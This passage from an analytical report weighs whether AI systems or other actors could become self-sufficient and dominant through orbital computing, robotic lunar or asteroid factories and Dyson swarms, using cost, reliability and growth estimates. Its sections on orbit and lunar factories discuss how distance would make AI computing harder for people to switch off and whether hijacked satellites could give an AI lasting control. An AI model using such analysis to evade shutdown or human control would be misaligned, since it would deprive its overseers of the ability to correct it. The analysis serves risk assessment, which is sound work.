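| 10 | 10 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $19 |

These are SpaceX's own costs, and it could charge other companies more. Reusing the booster halves the cost of a launch, and reusing the ship more than halves it again.

SpaceX has made progress on Starship since Forethought's study. Starship first reached orbit in September, on its 14th test flight (Smith 2026, *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit*). On the 15th flight, the ship released 26 Starlink satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and returned on 14 November, when the launch tower's arms caught it. The booster exploded, although SpaceX had caught three boosters on earlier flights (Dunn 2026, *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms*). The catch does not prove that a ship can fly again, because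 engineers still have to check its heat shield and engines (Greenwood 2026, *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*). The $93 figure assumes ten flights per ship, and SpaceX has not yet flown one twice.

Forethought also compared total costs for building and running a gigawatt of computing for five years. Each total includes $25.6 billion for computing hardware.

| Location | Main assumption | Cost in billions of dollars |
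|---|---|---|
| Ground | Power from the grid | 37.6 |
| Ground | Its own solar panels and gas | 36.8 |
| Ground | Off the grid, with full battery backup | 42.5 |
| Orbit | Launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 |
| Orbit | Launch at $100 per kg | 35.0 |
| Orbit | Launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 |

At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, computing in orbit costs about the same as computing on the ground. It is an estimated 7% cheaper than ground computing on grid power, but that estimate assumes servers 17% lighter than those on the ground, and a few wrong assumptions could easily erase the saving. Cheaper launches can reduce the total cost only so far, because most of it is computing hardware. Speed may be a stronger motive, since new data centres in many parts of the United States wait up to five years for a grid connection.

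Forethought expects orbit to hold little of the world's computing before 2030, unless AI transforms the economy first. In its slow scenario, about 4 gigawatts of computing reach orbit during 2031. In its fast scenario, orbit holds up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about as much as forecasters expect companies to build on the ground by then. The fast scenario requires rapid rocket reuse by 2027 and more than 10,000 launches in a single year, whereas Starship has made 15 test flights since 2023. Even with enough rockets, there might not be enough chips to fill them.

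The exception for AI is important because automated factories that doubled every year or two, as in Binder's model, could produce rockets and satellites much faster than either scenario assumes.

### Cooling and launch capacity

In *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American policy institute, Tokos (2026) questions whether companies could cool large data centres in space. Tokos cites a calculation that one such data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators, but does not state the data centre's power. By Turyshev's ratio, that area could cool about 80 megawatts of computing. Radiators on this scale are physically possible, so the objection depends on their weight and cost.

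The Space Station's 1990s radiators get rid of about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought thinks that warmer carbon-fibre radiators could manage about 175. NASA's ground tests of similar materials suggest about 90, and Tokos is right that nobody has demonstrated such radiators at the necessary scale. With the Space Station's design, cooling would add about $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, bringing the total to $38.5 billion, slightly more than a data centre on the grid would cost. Cooling therefore looks like a moderate expense if launches become cheap.

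Launch capacity is a bigger obstacle. With repair equipment, spare parts and a reserve satellite, Turyshev's design weighs about 50 to 75 tonnes per megawatt. Launching a gigawatt would take 333 to 500 Starship flights carrying 150 tonnes each. When Forethought did its study, US site approvals allowed 145 Starship launches a year. Regulators could raise that limit, but SpaceX is still far from launching that often.

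### Repairs

Technicians replace failed chips in data centres on the ground. Forethought's model assumes that nobody will do this in orbit, so operators would accept the losses and launch new satellites. Turyshev instead asked what it would take for robots to do the repairs.

His one-megawatt cluster has ten working satellites, one spare, and 200 removable cartridges that hold the computers. Each year it would need about 70 replacements because of failure or wear, and another 323 to 349 planned in advance, often to install newer equipment. These roughly 400 replacements would use 5.3 to 9.0 tonnes of supplies a year.

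To change a cartridge, the system moves the cartridge's work elsewhere, then cuts its power and coolant and drains any stored electricity. A machine pulls the old cartridge out, inspects the bay, and inserts and tests the new one. If a cartridge loses its coolant while switched on, it warms by about 0.4 °C per second and uses up its safety margin in about a minute.

The work would take only 560 to 700 hours a year, at most a fifth of what one robot could do, although Turyshev would install three or four kinds of robot in case one failed. Reliability is much harder to achieve. A gigawatt would require about 400,000 jobs a year, so even if robots on site could finish 99% of them, 4,000 would still need outside help. Turyshev thinks that even for the first megawatt, the robots should be able to finish 99.9% of jobs, and preferably 99.99%.

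Some jobs might defeat every available robot and person. If each of N jobs has a probability p of ending this way, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

One megawatt would need about 4,800 jobs over 12 years. To keep the chance of any permanent failure below 5%, the chance that a given job ends in one has to be below about 1 in 93,000.

*Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) estimates that a gigawatt of orbital computing would also need up to 25 tonnes of parts a day. At that rate, it would need a full Starship about every six days. If all 145 permitted launches carried nothing but supplies, they could maintain only about 2.4 to 4.1 gigawatts. Sending a crew of four to six technicians instead of robots would cost $500 million to $1.5 billion a year.

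Existing space robots have done some of the necessary tasks, but only a few times each. Operators on the ground have used a robot called Dextre to replace batteries and cameras on the Space Station. Commercial spacecraft have docked with ageing satellites to extend their lives. Turyshev notes that none of these missions has shown robots exchanging cartridges by themselves hundreds of times a year, or repairing a broken repair robot.

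The missions reviewed in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), including recent ones, have not established that robots can recover other robots, the ability that matters most for self-sufficiency. The paper reports that a servicing spacecraft, the Mission Robotic Vehicle, launched in July 2026, but that the launch did not demonstrate a repair. NASA cancelled another servicing mission, OSAM-1, because of cost, technical, schedule and partnership problems. The cancellation is only moderate evidence against Turyshev's design, because OSAM-1 was meant for a satellite not built for servicing, whereas his satellites would have standard latches and removable parts.

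### A fleet without resupply

Suppose that nobody can repair or resupply the satellites, and that a fraction f of the remaining computing fails each year. A fleet that starts with C₀ has

C(t) = C₀ × (1 − f)^t

left after t years. Forethought uses 9% for f, based on failures in a cluster of 16,384 chips that Meta ran on the ground. After five years the fleet keeps 0.91⁵ = 0.62, or 62%, of its computing, and it falls to half after about seven years and four months.

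Nobody knows how often chips would fail in a large fleet in space. Satellites avoid dust and humidity, but radiation can destroy chips, and some orbits repeatedly heat and cool them. Whole satellites can also fail. Turyshev's target is an annual loss rate of 1 to 3%, and one row of the table includes the 3% figure.

| Yearly loss | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
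|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of computing | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 9% of computing | 91% | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 9% of computing and 3% of satellites | 88% | 69% | 54% | 29% |
| 15% of computing | 85% | 61% | 44% | 20% |

The ten-year figures are probably too high, because the formula assumes a constant failure rate, whereas pumps and batteries fail more often as they wear out. Satellites in low orbits also need propellant to counter drag from the thin air and to avoid collisions. Each Starlink satellite makes 35 to 40 avoidance manoeuvres a year.

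A fleet cut off from Earth could therefore keep much of its computing for several years, but it would fall behind quickly if people went on building data centres. If the fleet started with as much computing as everyone on the ground, and the amount on the ground doubled every year, it would have about 2% as much as the ground after five years. Researchers concluded in 2026 that hijacked satellites alone would probably not give an AI system lasting control.

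### What orbit adds to self-sufficiency

Orbital computing mainly gives an AI system more time to run without human workers. A ground data centre stops soon after its power supply fails, while satellites could keep running for years after people stopped operating power stations. This matters most to a system that only has to outlast scattered human survivors, the case that Vermeer's team at RAND considered. Satellites could supply its computing for that period, but any robots it used on the ground would still need power and repairs.

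Distance also makes the computers harder to switch off by hand, although people could still try to cut off their communications or attack them. Spreading the computing over thousands of satellites protects it against isolated failures, but production would have much less redundancy, because all the satellites would depend on the same few chip plants and, for now, on one rocket, Starship. Forethought found that Starship's competitors were several years behind.

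Moving computing to orbit makes closure harder. The chips, solar panels, radiators and rockets all come from Earth, so an AI system maintaining its own satellites would have to run a rocket industry as well as a chip industry. The launch rate also limits the fleet's size. If rockets delivered one gigawatt of computing a year, 9% of chips failed each year and satellites were retired after five years, the fleet would level off at about 4 gigawatts. To grow beyond that without more launches from Earth, the system would need factories in space that could make whole satellites, including the chips.

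## Assessing factories on the Moon and asteroids

A factory in space could make its heaviest parts from local material, such as lunar soil, instead of launching them from Earth. The Moon's gravity is a sixth of Earth's, so a lunar factory could launch its products with much smaller rockets. The hard part is growing a few delivered machines into an industry that can make everything it uses.

### Crude machines first, chips last

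In 2013, Metzger and colleagues, then at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, published a plan for building industry on the Moon. Its prices and robotics forecasts date from about 2012. The first set of machines would weigh 7.7 tonnes and consist of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, a power station and three humanoid robots. It would use 64 kilowatts to turn 20 kg of soil into about 4 kg of parts each hour.

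This set can't copy itself, because it makes no electronics and the metal it produces is a weak mixture of whatever the soil contains. It builds a second generation that is cruder than the first and 2.5 times as heavy. Each later generation makes better materials and more of its own electronics.

| Generation | What it makes | Where its electronics come from | Who controls the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
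| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Earth, inside finished machines | People, remotely or at a lunar outpost |
| 2 | The same, in larger amounts | Earth, as boxes of electronics | People, remotely |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals | Mostly Earth, plus crude local components | People, remotely |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90% local, but chips from Earth | People, with trials of autonomy |
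| 4 | Advanced materials, lithography machines | 95% local | The robots, under close supervision |
| 5 | Chips, and robots for the asteroid belt | 99% local | The robots, under loose supervision |
| 6 | Everything it needs | All local | The robots, almost entirely |

Starting with a seed that cannot fully copy itself saves launch mass. A fully self-replicating seed would have to include chipmaking equipment, which is heavy and would take up much of the industry's output to reproduce. Even NASA's 1980 design, which fell a few per cent short of full replication, weighed 100 tonnes. In the newer plan, most of the mass comes from the Moon and people on Earth provide the knowledge, so the industry can advance from the machines of the 1700s to those of the 2000s without reinventing them.

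The speed of the printers largely determines how long this takes. If a set weighs M kilograms and its successor is c times as heavy, the time it takes to make the successor is roughly

T = c × M / (n × r × u),

where n is the number of printers, r is what each one makes per hour, and u is the share of the time with enough sunlight to run. Metzger and colleagues assume 0.5 kg an hour, and sunlight 70% of the time on a high peak near one of the poles. The first set would then make its successor in about nine months. Commercial printers at the time managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour, and at 0.1 kg the same job would take nearly four years. The plan's answer is to print moulds and cast most of the parts, which Metzger and colleagues expect to raise output to 1 kg an hour. Location matters too. Away from the poles, sunlight would be available only 40% of the time, and the finished industry would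 be less than a tenth as large.

In one of the plan's two cases, the machines run at full speed, and the industry grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes while importing 41 tonnes from Earth. In the other, the machines stand idle half the time until the industry makes its own electronics, and it grows to only 156 tonnes while importing 12. A small industry needs few imported circuit boards and robot parts, so waiting for local electronics before expanding is cheaper, but it causes a delay of about eight years.

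By the fifth generation, the industry uses about 32 megawatts. Metzger and colleagues extrapolate that if it then tripled every year, it would use more energy than the United States within another 11 years. That growth rate means a doubling time of under eight months. Binder's estimated doubling times for industry on Earth are that short only when he assumes cheaper equipment and a free choice of production methods, so this part of the plan is much more speculative than the first few generations.

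Even the finished industry might not be able to run advanced AI. Its first chips would hold fewer transistors than Earth's, though enough to control furnaces and robots. The model does not cover the later generations that are meant to match Earth's best chips.

### What the robots have to do

Fast printers help only if the robots can assemble the parts. In the model, one robot is assumed to take four weeks to assemble an average machine in the first generation and eight weeks in the last. The first set has 21 machines, counting the robots, so assembling a similar set takes 84 robot-weeks. Three robots could assemble between three and four sets in two years, the length of a generation in the main cases. If they were three times slower, they could finish only one.

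Metzger and colleagues tested this change in the model. Sending enough extra robots to make up for the slower work raised the launch mass to about 83 tonnes. Allowing more time for each generation instead would avoid the extra launches but add six to eight years.

Four weeks per machine may be a reasonable pace. A robot arm working continuously at the speed of the one in Apple's experiments could do about 8,600 simple tasks in that time. But assembling a chemical plant requires fastening screws and fitting connectors, which robots still do badly.

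A more serious weakness is that the model does not simulate breakdowns, although it leaves some margin for them by retiring most machines after one generation. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, warned that the model might prove "far too simplistic" if hardware failed with nobody there to fix it. He recommended starting beside an inhabited lunar outpost. As evidence that robots could eventually manage alone, he described a Fanuc factory near Mount Fuji where robots built about 50 other robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. A lunar factory would at first lack that factory's tidy, purpose-built interior and the human economy that supplied it.

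The plan's assumptions about control have held up better. Because of a delay of about 2.5 seconds, operators on Earth would work in a simulation of the scene while the robot copied their movements. More robots would require more operators unless the robots became more independent. Metzger and colleagues relied on a forecast that robots would learn from simple success and failure by 2030, which they thought would be enough for the Moon, and general AI models can already do far more.

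An AI system might therefore replace the operators long before the Moon had advanced chips of its own. The model in Apple's experiments already needed minutes of reasoning for each task, so a radio delay of a few seconds would hardly matter, and the model could run in a data centre on Earth. The factory could pass the labour test but fail the test of reach, because people could stop it by cutting the radio link or the data centre's power.

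### What it would cost

In November 2026 Clark estimated that Starship could land the plan's 12 to 41 tonnes on the Moon for $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion "at list prices". The estimate covers launches and refuelling, because Starship has to take on more propellant in orbit before it can go on to the Moon. Clark does not give the price of a launch or the number of refuelling flights. If a launch cost $100 million and each landing took 14 launches, the lower total would pay for one landing and the higher total for three. The lower total would then be far too low, because the plan spreads its 12 tonnes over several deliveries, and even two landings would cost $2.8 billion.

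Another check uses the assumption by Metzger and colleagues that landing one kilogram near a lunar pole requires launching four kilograms into low orbit. At the 2026 price of about $1,500 per kilogram, launching 48 tonnes would cost $72 million and launching 164 tonnes would cost $246 million. Clark's totals are 17 to 21 times as high, probably in large part because Starship is so big that it would use most of its propellant to move itself. A smaller lander might reduce launch costs, but someone would have to develop it. Clark's upper figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for transport, while the lower one is probably based on too few landings.

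It leaves out the machines, their development and the people who would operate them. In 2016, Metzger made a crude estimate of the hardware's cost based on the International Space Station, which cost about $360 million per tonne. At that rate, everything launched into low orbit would cost $17 billion to $60 billion. He expected the real cost to be far lower, since factory equipment does not have to keep anyone alive and many of the parts would be identical. An outpost for repair crews would add to the cost, and a study he cites put a small one at $88 billion over 16 years.

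Several governments could afford such a programme, and a large company could pay for the transport. Lack of money is therefore unlikely to delay a seed factory for long once people believe it would work.

### Other designs

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, asks what traces alien machines might have left near Earth and describes the kind of lunar factory they could have built. A fully grown module weighs 20 tonnes and draws 2 megawatts. That is 100 kilowatts per tonne, compared with about 8 for Metzger's first set and about 17 for NASA's 1980 factory.

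If Ellery's figure is right, the power supply could outweigh the factory. Generating two megawatts would take a solar array 100 metres on each side. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, gives 2.8 kg per square metre for ordinary flexible panels, so the array would weigh 28 tonnes. The lightest panels Shubov lists would reduce this to 3.5 tonnes and cost $250 million. A self-replicating module would also have to copy its power supply, because otherwise it would soon have to stop replicating.

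Ellery would use nuclear reactors built from lunar material, because they also work at night. Average lunar soil contains about 0.3 parts per million of uranium, so even with perfect recovery a factory would have to process more than 3 million tonnes of soil for each tonne of uranium. Some lunar minerals are far richer in uranium, and reactors can turn thorium, which is more common, into usable fuel. But a factory that built reactors would also need fuel processing, control rods and graphite, which would make closure harder.

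Shubov's own design relies on people. Tens of thousands of computers on Earth would control the lunar version, which would make simple parts itself and import complicated machines. Versions on Mercury, Mars or in the asteroid belt would have astronauts on site, and their number would nearly double each time the factory doubled. Such an industry could grow very large and still depend on people almost as much. Shubov thinks a fully independent factory may be possible only in the very distant future, though that judgement predates today's AI models.

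The same paper supports Metzger's idea of replacing most of the printing with faster methods. A 25-tonne machine that makes steel pipe can produce its own weight in pipe in two days. Most parts must pass through several machines, so Shubov estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole process. But a pipe machine makes only pipe, so a factory built this way needs many more kinds of machine.

*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) describes the design that relies least on human control. It simulates an 8.6-tonne seed landing on Atira, an asteroid nearly 5 km across. In the simulation, four spider-like robots build almost 3,000 more, along with 23,500 simpler machines. Together they turn much of the asteroid into the frame of a space station in 12 years.

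Jensen keeps electronics to a minimum. The simpler machines, which do most of the work, run on clockwork and on engines powered by solar heat, which the robots can build from rough metal and glass. Each new robot needs only about 1 kg of imported circuits and solar cells, and imports make up 1 to 5% of the robots and machines. The landing craft produces seven building tiles an hour, and building the station at that rate would take more than 4 million years.

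But the robots stop multiplying when the imported parts run out, and Jensen does not intend them to make chips or solar cells. Most of the machines exist only as rough designs, and Jensen bases the time needed to build them largely on estimates of how many welds they need.

| Design | Mass sent from Earth | Share made locally | Power | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12 or 41 in total | Rises to 100% by the sixth generation | 64 kW at first | Remote operators, then loose supervision |
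| Ellery | 20 tonnes for a fully grown module | Nearly all, or all with asteroid metals added | 2 MW per module | None |
| Shubov | No fixed figure | Almost all parts, but not complicated machines | Solar panels from Earth at first | Constant, from Earth |
| Jensen | 8.6 tonnes | 95 to 99%, until imports run out | Solar | None intended |

Jensen's robots work without people because their controllers come from Earth. Metzger's industry makes its own controllers, but only after years of human help. Ellery's module has neither limit, but Ellery imagines it being built by a civilisation that has already solved these problems. None of the four designs shows how an industry could start small, work alone and make advanced chips.

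### Results so far

Experimenters have made the most progress with oxygen, which makes up over 40% of lunar soil by mass. According to Metzger and colleagues, NASA and its partners tested small oxygen plants on volcanic soil in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010. In 2023 NASA extracted oxygen from imitation lunar soil in a vacuum chamber. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover had by then made 122 grams of oxygen on Mars, but it used carbon dioxide from the air, and the Moon has no air.

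Metals and solar cells are at an earlier stage. Ellery cites laboratory work from 2024 on extracting silica, alumina and aluminium from imitation lunar highland soil. The space company Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells and wire from imitation lunar soil. China sent bricks of imitation lunar soil to its space station in 2024 to test how well they withstand conditions in space.

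These results show that the basic chemistry works, but they are weak evidence that a plant could run for years on the Moon, where the dust is abrasive and most places are dark for two weeks at a time.

Robots have handled very little soil on the Moon itself. China's Chang'e-6 lander drilled and scooped up nearly 2 kg on the far side in 2024 and sent it to Earth. Metzger's first set would process that much every six minutes. In 2025 an American lander carrying a drill to look for ice near the south pole landed on its side, and the drill never reached the soil. People on Earth plan most of what lunar robots do, although the machines can land and avoid obstacles by themselves.

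### Missions and announcements

Some of the missing evidence may come from missions that governments are already paying for. In 2025 NASA chose Blue Origin to deliver VIPER, a rover that will look for ice near the Moon's south pole, with a landing planned for late 2027. The ice would supply hydrogen, and the frozen gases mixed with it contain carbon and nitrogen. All three elements are scarce elsewhere on the Moon. China plans to test brickmaking with real lunar soil on Chang'e-8, towards the end of the decade. NASA also aims to complete a permanent base with a nuclear reactor by 2032, according to Kovac's Scientific American article *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. These projects would test digging, power and repair, but none has to produce a machine that makes other machines.

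Musk's plan is still only an announcement. In August 2026 he told investors that SpaceX would build satellite factories on the Moon, staffed largely by robots, "faster than you think". He said the factories would let people launch 1,000 times, and perhaps a million times, the economy of Earth "in terms of intelligence". Kovac notes that Musk does not always meet his timelines. SpaceX's space business lost $542 million that quarter, and its AI operations lost $1.257 billion.

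Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that the idea made economic sense because satellites would need less fuel to leave the Moon. Fuel is a small part of a launch's cost, but low gravity also allows smaller and simpler rockets, so his conclusion may still be right.

A lunar factory that makes satellites could succeed commercially without full closure. Most of the weight of an orbital data centre is in its solar panels, radiators and frame, which the factory might make from local aluminium, silicon and glass. The chips are light enough to send from Earth. SpaceX would therefore have a good reason to make the heavy parts on the Moon, but little reason to develop chipmaking there, which is the hardest part of a lunar industry.

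### A metallurgist's objections

The most specific criticism of these designs comes from Peter Marinko, a Swedish metallurgist with a background in industrial process engineering. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), he argues that engineers have skipped over the hardest step, turning raw rock into machine parts. He is writing about probes that travel between stars and copy themselves using material from asteroids, but most of his points also apply to the Moon.

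He begins with concentrating ore. On Earth, plants separate useful minerals from waste by letting heavy grains sink, or by treating the grains in water so that the useful ones cling to air bubbles and rise. An asteroid has almost no gravity and no liquid water. Magnets and electric fields could in principle separate the grains, but nobody has used them on an industrial scale in such conditions, and they work poorly on fine dust that clings together.

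Ellery also considers asteroids a bad place for a factory and chooses the Moon, which has enough gravity to settle and move material. Readers of Marinko's article added that a factory on an asteroid could spin to imitate gravity, and that magnets could pick out the grains of iron and nickel in many asteroids. Metzger's early generations of machines avoid most of the separation problem by refining unsorted soil into poor alloys. These are good enough for frames and beams, but a factory would still have to concentrate scarce metals.

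Marinko's next objection is that making metal from ore requires a substance such as carbon or hydrogen to remove the oxygen, and a heat-resistant furnace lining, which must itself be made in a furnace. On the Moon, a plant would also have to recycle nearly all its chemicals. Marinko knows of no study that works through this loop in a detailed flowsheet, listing every material that enters and leaves each step.

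The first furnace can come from Earth, so the factory only has to make a new lining before the old one fails. Alumina, which is abundant in the lunar highlands, withstands very high temperatures. Ellery also gives a long chain of reactions that recover acid and other chemicals for reuse, but the reactions alone don't show how much a plant would lose each cycle. If it recovered 99% of its acid each cycle, it would have to replace the equivalent of its entire stock every 100 cycles, and the chlorine in that acid is scarce on the Moon. One reader, citing a friend who had researched the subject, thought metalworking in space could be ready within a decade or two, but nobody has answered Marinko's request for a flowsheet.

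He then discusses the last few per cent of parts in the NASA study, which include bearings, sensors, chips and electrical insulation. Nearly all insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil or gas. Glass and ceramic can replace it, but they are brittle and heavy, and coating fine wires with them requires quite different equipment.

The objection about insulation has good answers. Ellery proposes keeping bare wires apart with parts made from lunar clay, as old houses did with porcelain knobs and tubes. Ellery also proposes flexible silicone, which is about one-third carbon by weight. Lunar soil contains roughly 100 parts per million of carbon, so each kilogram of silicone would require more than 3 tonnes of soil. Ice at the Moon's poles and some kinds of asteroid contain much more carbon, so silicone is possible but would limit where the factory could be.

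Nobody offered an equally good reply about chips. One reader noted that space provides the vacuum that chip plants on Earth spend heavily to create, but called chipmaking the biggest obstacle to self-replication and thought it would take a new process that builds chips up instead of carving them. Metzger and colleagues schedule lithography machines for the fourth generation but do not say how robots would build them. Marinko suspects that fitting a chip plant into a seed "may be the entire problem", and nothing in the published designs shows otherwise.

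Marinko's last objection is ageing. A probe travelling to another star would have to last tens of thousands of years, while the Voyager spacecraft, the oldest evidence available, have lasted about 50. Radiation damages materials, metals slowly deform, and solder joints change even when unused. The repair equipment ages as well.

A trip to the Moon takes days, so the voyage itself is no obstacle. Metzger's plan needs most of its machines to last only about two years before better ones replace them. But Marinko's general rule, that replication must be faster than decay, is the same as the growth test. A lunar factory with a long chain of fragile processes could fail that test even if every process worked when new.

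### Demonstrations that would show real progress

The abilities on this list are in rough order of difficulty. A useful lunar base would need some of them anyway, so achieving the first few would not mean that anyone was trying to build a self-replicating industry.

1. In a sealed vacuum chamber on Earth, robots turn imitation soil into finished machine parts for several months, and their operators publish every input and loss.
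2. A plant on the Moon makes oxygen and metal from local soil and restarts after several lunar nights.
3. Robots keep that plant running for a year, including repairs to one another, while the hours of human help fall.
4. The plant makes furnace linings for its own use, and solar cells that produce more energy than it took to make them.
5. The machines build a second working set of machines and import only the electronics.
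6. The second set builds a third at least as quickly, with fewer imports per tonne.
7. The factory makes the chips in its own controllers, using a lithography machine that it also built.
8. It makes enough chips to run the AI that directs it, and replaces them faster than they fail.

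## Judging whether growth beyond Earth would settle who holds power

An industry that could make everything it needed from lunar or asteroid material would have room to grow far beyond what is possible on Earth. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and less than a billionth of that reaches Earth. Expansion into space could therefore be a separate danger if an AI system, company or government that was weak on Earth became dominant by expanding first. Alternatively, whoever was already dominant on Earth might end up controlling space as well.

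### Three contests

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, describes three contests for long-term control. In the first, an actor could gain control of Earth through the most powerful AI or through self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the second contest is for the Solar System. An actor would win it by controlling a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The third is for the galaxy and depends on who reaches other stars first. Stone guesses that the first contest accounts for about 70% of what will determine the long-term future, the second for about 30%, and the third for almost nothing.

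His main worry is the second contest. In his scenario, an asteroid mining company starts making solar collectors, which power more mining, which supplies material for more collectors. He estimates that after four years the company would have about 80 times its original collector area. If it had initially invested $500 million, a rival starting at that point would need $40 billion to catch up. Several governments could find $40 billion, so the cost alone would not protect the company's lead. Stone adds a better argument, that a rival might take too long to build and launch so much equipment.

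He thinks construction could start between 2035 and 2060 and that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years. He calls this range his subjective opinion, and it relies heavily on an older calculation.

### Dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how quickly machines could take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread through the universe, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens. Their model has five assumptions:

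- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that hits a collector becomes usable energy on Mercury.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit.

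Each new collector supplies energy for lifting more material, so the work speeds up. The machines finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years and 85 days, and they remove most of its mass in the last four years.

A rough calculation shows how strong this feedback is. Near Mercury, each square metre of collector receives about 9,160 watts, of which about 305 watts goes into lifting. A new square metre weighs 3.92 kg, and since half the rock is waste, the machines have to lift 7.84 kg. This takes

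7.84 kg × 9 MJ/kg ÷ 305 W ≈ 231,000 seconds,

or 2.7 days. One collector can therefore supply the lifting energy for about 136 more each year. The five-year wait is what holds growth back. Using the same formula for delays as for factories on Earth, the swarm's doubling time comes to about eight months. If processing took one year instead of five, it would be about ten weeks.

The model probably overestimates some delays and underestimates others. It allows five years to make a thin sheet of metal, which Stone thinks might take advanced robots only days or weeks. But although it includes energy and waiting time, it omits the diggers, refineries and launchers, which would have to multiply as fast as the collectors. In Binder's calculations for Earth, making such equipment is most of the work. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that machines can already do every task and copy themselves. They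 call such technologies plausible "over the next few millennia", so their 31-year estimate doesn't cover when the project could begin.

Heat is another problem. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the launch equipment would melt long before the planet was fully taken apart. If the swarm sent all the Sun's power to Mercury and that power turned into heat, the surface would reach about 97,000 °C. If the machines kept the surface at 2,000 kelvin, roughly where its rock and iron melt, and as much energy went into lifting material as into heat, disassembly would take about 850 years.

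This is a good objection to the 31-year figure, but it hardly affects the question of power, because whoever ran the project would be far ahead of everyone on Earth before waste heat became a serious limit. At 2,000 kelvin, Mercury would give off about 6.7 × 10¹⁹ watts of waste heat, and the machines would use the same amount again for lifting. Each is nearly four million times the roughly 1.8 × 10¹³ watts people use now.

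Builders could also do without Mercury. Asteroids are spread out, so they lose heat more easily. The main belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but at the same thickness it could still cover 0.7% of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* describes a swarm of 5.5 billion satellites, built on Mars, that would capture 0.74 to 2.77% of the Sun's output.

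Even a much smaller swarm would be enormously powerful. If collectors covered 0.1% of the sphere and converted a third of the light, they would supply

0.001 × ⅓ × 3.8 × 10²⁶ W ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ W,

about seven billion times present human energy use. Matching present use would take only about 5,900 square kilometres of collectors near Mercury, a square 77 km on each side.

### What a head start is worth

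If two projects grow at the same rate and one starts L years earlier, the leader is ahead by a factor of

r = 2^(L/d),

where d is the doubling time. If both keep growing until no sunlight or material is left, the leader ends up with a share of r / (1 + r).

| Doubling time | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Four-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 64 times (98% of the total) | 4,096 times (over 99.9%) | Practically everything |
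| 7.6 months | 1.7 times (63%) | 3 times (75%) | 80 times (99%) |
| 1 year | 1.4 times (59%) | 2 times (67%) | 16 times (94%) |
| 2 years | 1.2 times (54%) | 1.4 times (59%) | 4 times (80%) |

Stone's factor of 80 after four years implies a doubling time of 7.6 months, which is close to the pace the Mercury model eventually reaches. But in the Mercury model, nothing grows for the first five years because the first new collectors are not yet in orbit. A rival who noticed the project after four years would be competing with one square kilometre of panels and a lot of half-finished material.

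Critics of Stone's argument doubted that anyone would get a four-year lead. The technology for a self-replicating industry in space would presumably also work on Earth, and every country that had it would race to expand rather than wait a year. If industry doubled every year, a six-month lead would give the leader 59% of the total, a strong position that still leaves a rival with 41%. The objection fails if industry doubles every month, because a six-month lead would then be decisive.

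Another critic argued that today's research on space manufacturing is as far from the industry Stone imagines as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery factory. Closing that gap quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret. Stone gives only about a 20% chance that someone could disguise a swarm as ordinary mining, and even then not for long. A long public programme would also give rivals time to copy it. If the leader spent ten years developing the machines and a rival finished one year later, the lead would be only one year. With a two-year doubling time, the leader would then have about 1.4 times as much industry as the rival.

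These calculations assume that the leader leaves its rivals alone. It might instead put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's, which Stone expects would start a race towards the closest orbit the materials could survive. Or it might leave Earth and stop others from following. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* examines one way to do this, which is to fill the orbits around Earth with sand or ball bearings. The debris could ruin the most useful orbits for satellites, but rockets, especially those with better shielding, could still pass through except under worst-case assumptions. The study leaves open whether a powerful first mover could stop launches in other ways, such as shooting rockets down. If it could, even a small lead might settle who holds power.

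### Whether Earth would decide it first

Tom Davidson thinks one country might pull ahead of all the others without going into space. His argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the accelerating growth that he and Hadshar expect after full automation. As growth speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger economic lead. A country one year ahead is one doubling ahead if economies double every year, but twelve doublings ahead if they double every month.

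Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, as the United States roughly does, and starts to grow L years before everyone else. If nobody else grows in the meantime, its share becomes

2^(L/d) / (2^(L/d) + 3).

With a doubling time of one year, a one-year lead would raise the leading country's share of world output to 40%, a two-year lead to 57% and a four-year lead to 84%. With a doubling time of two years, the country would need a four-year lead to reach 57%. Davidson considers half of world output the critical level, because below that the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow the leader.

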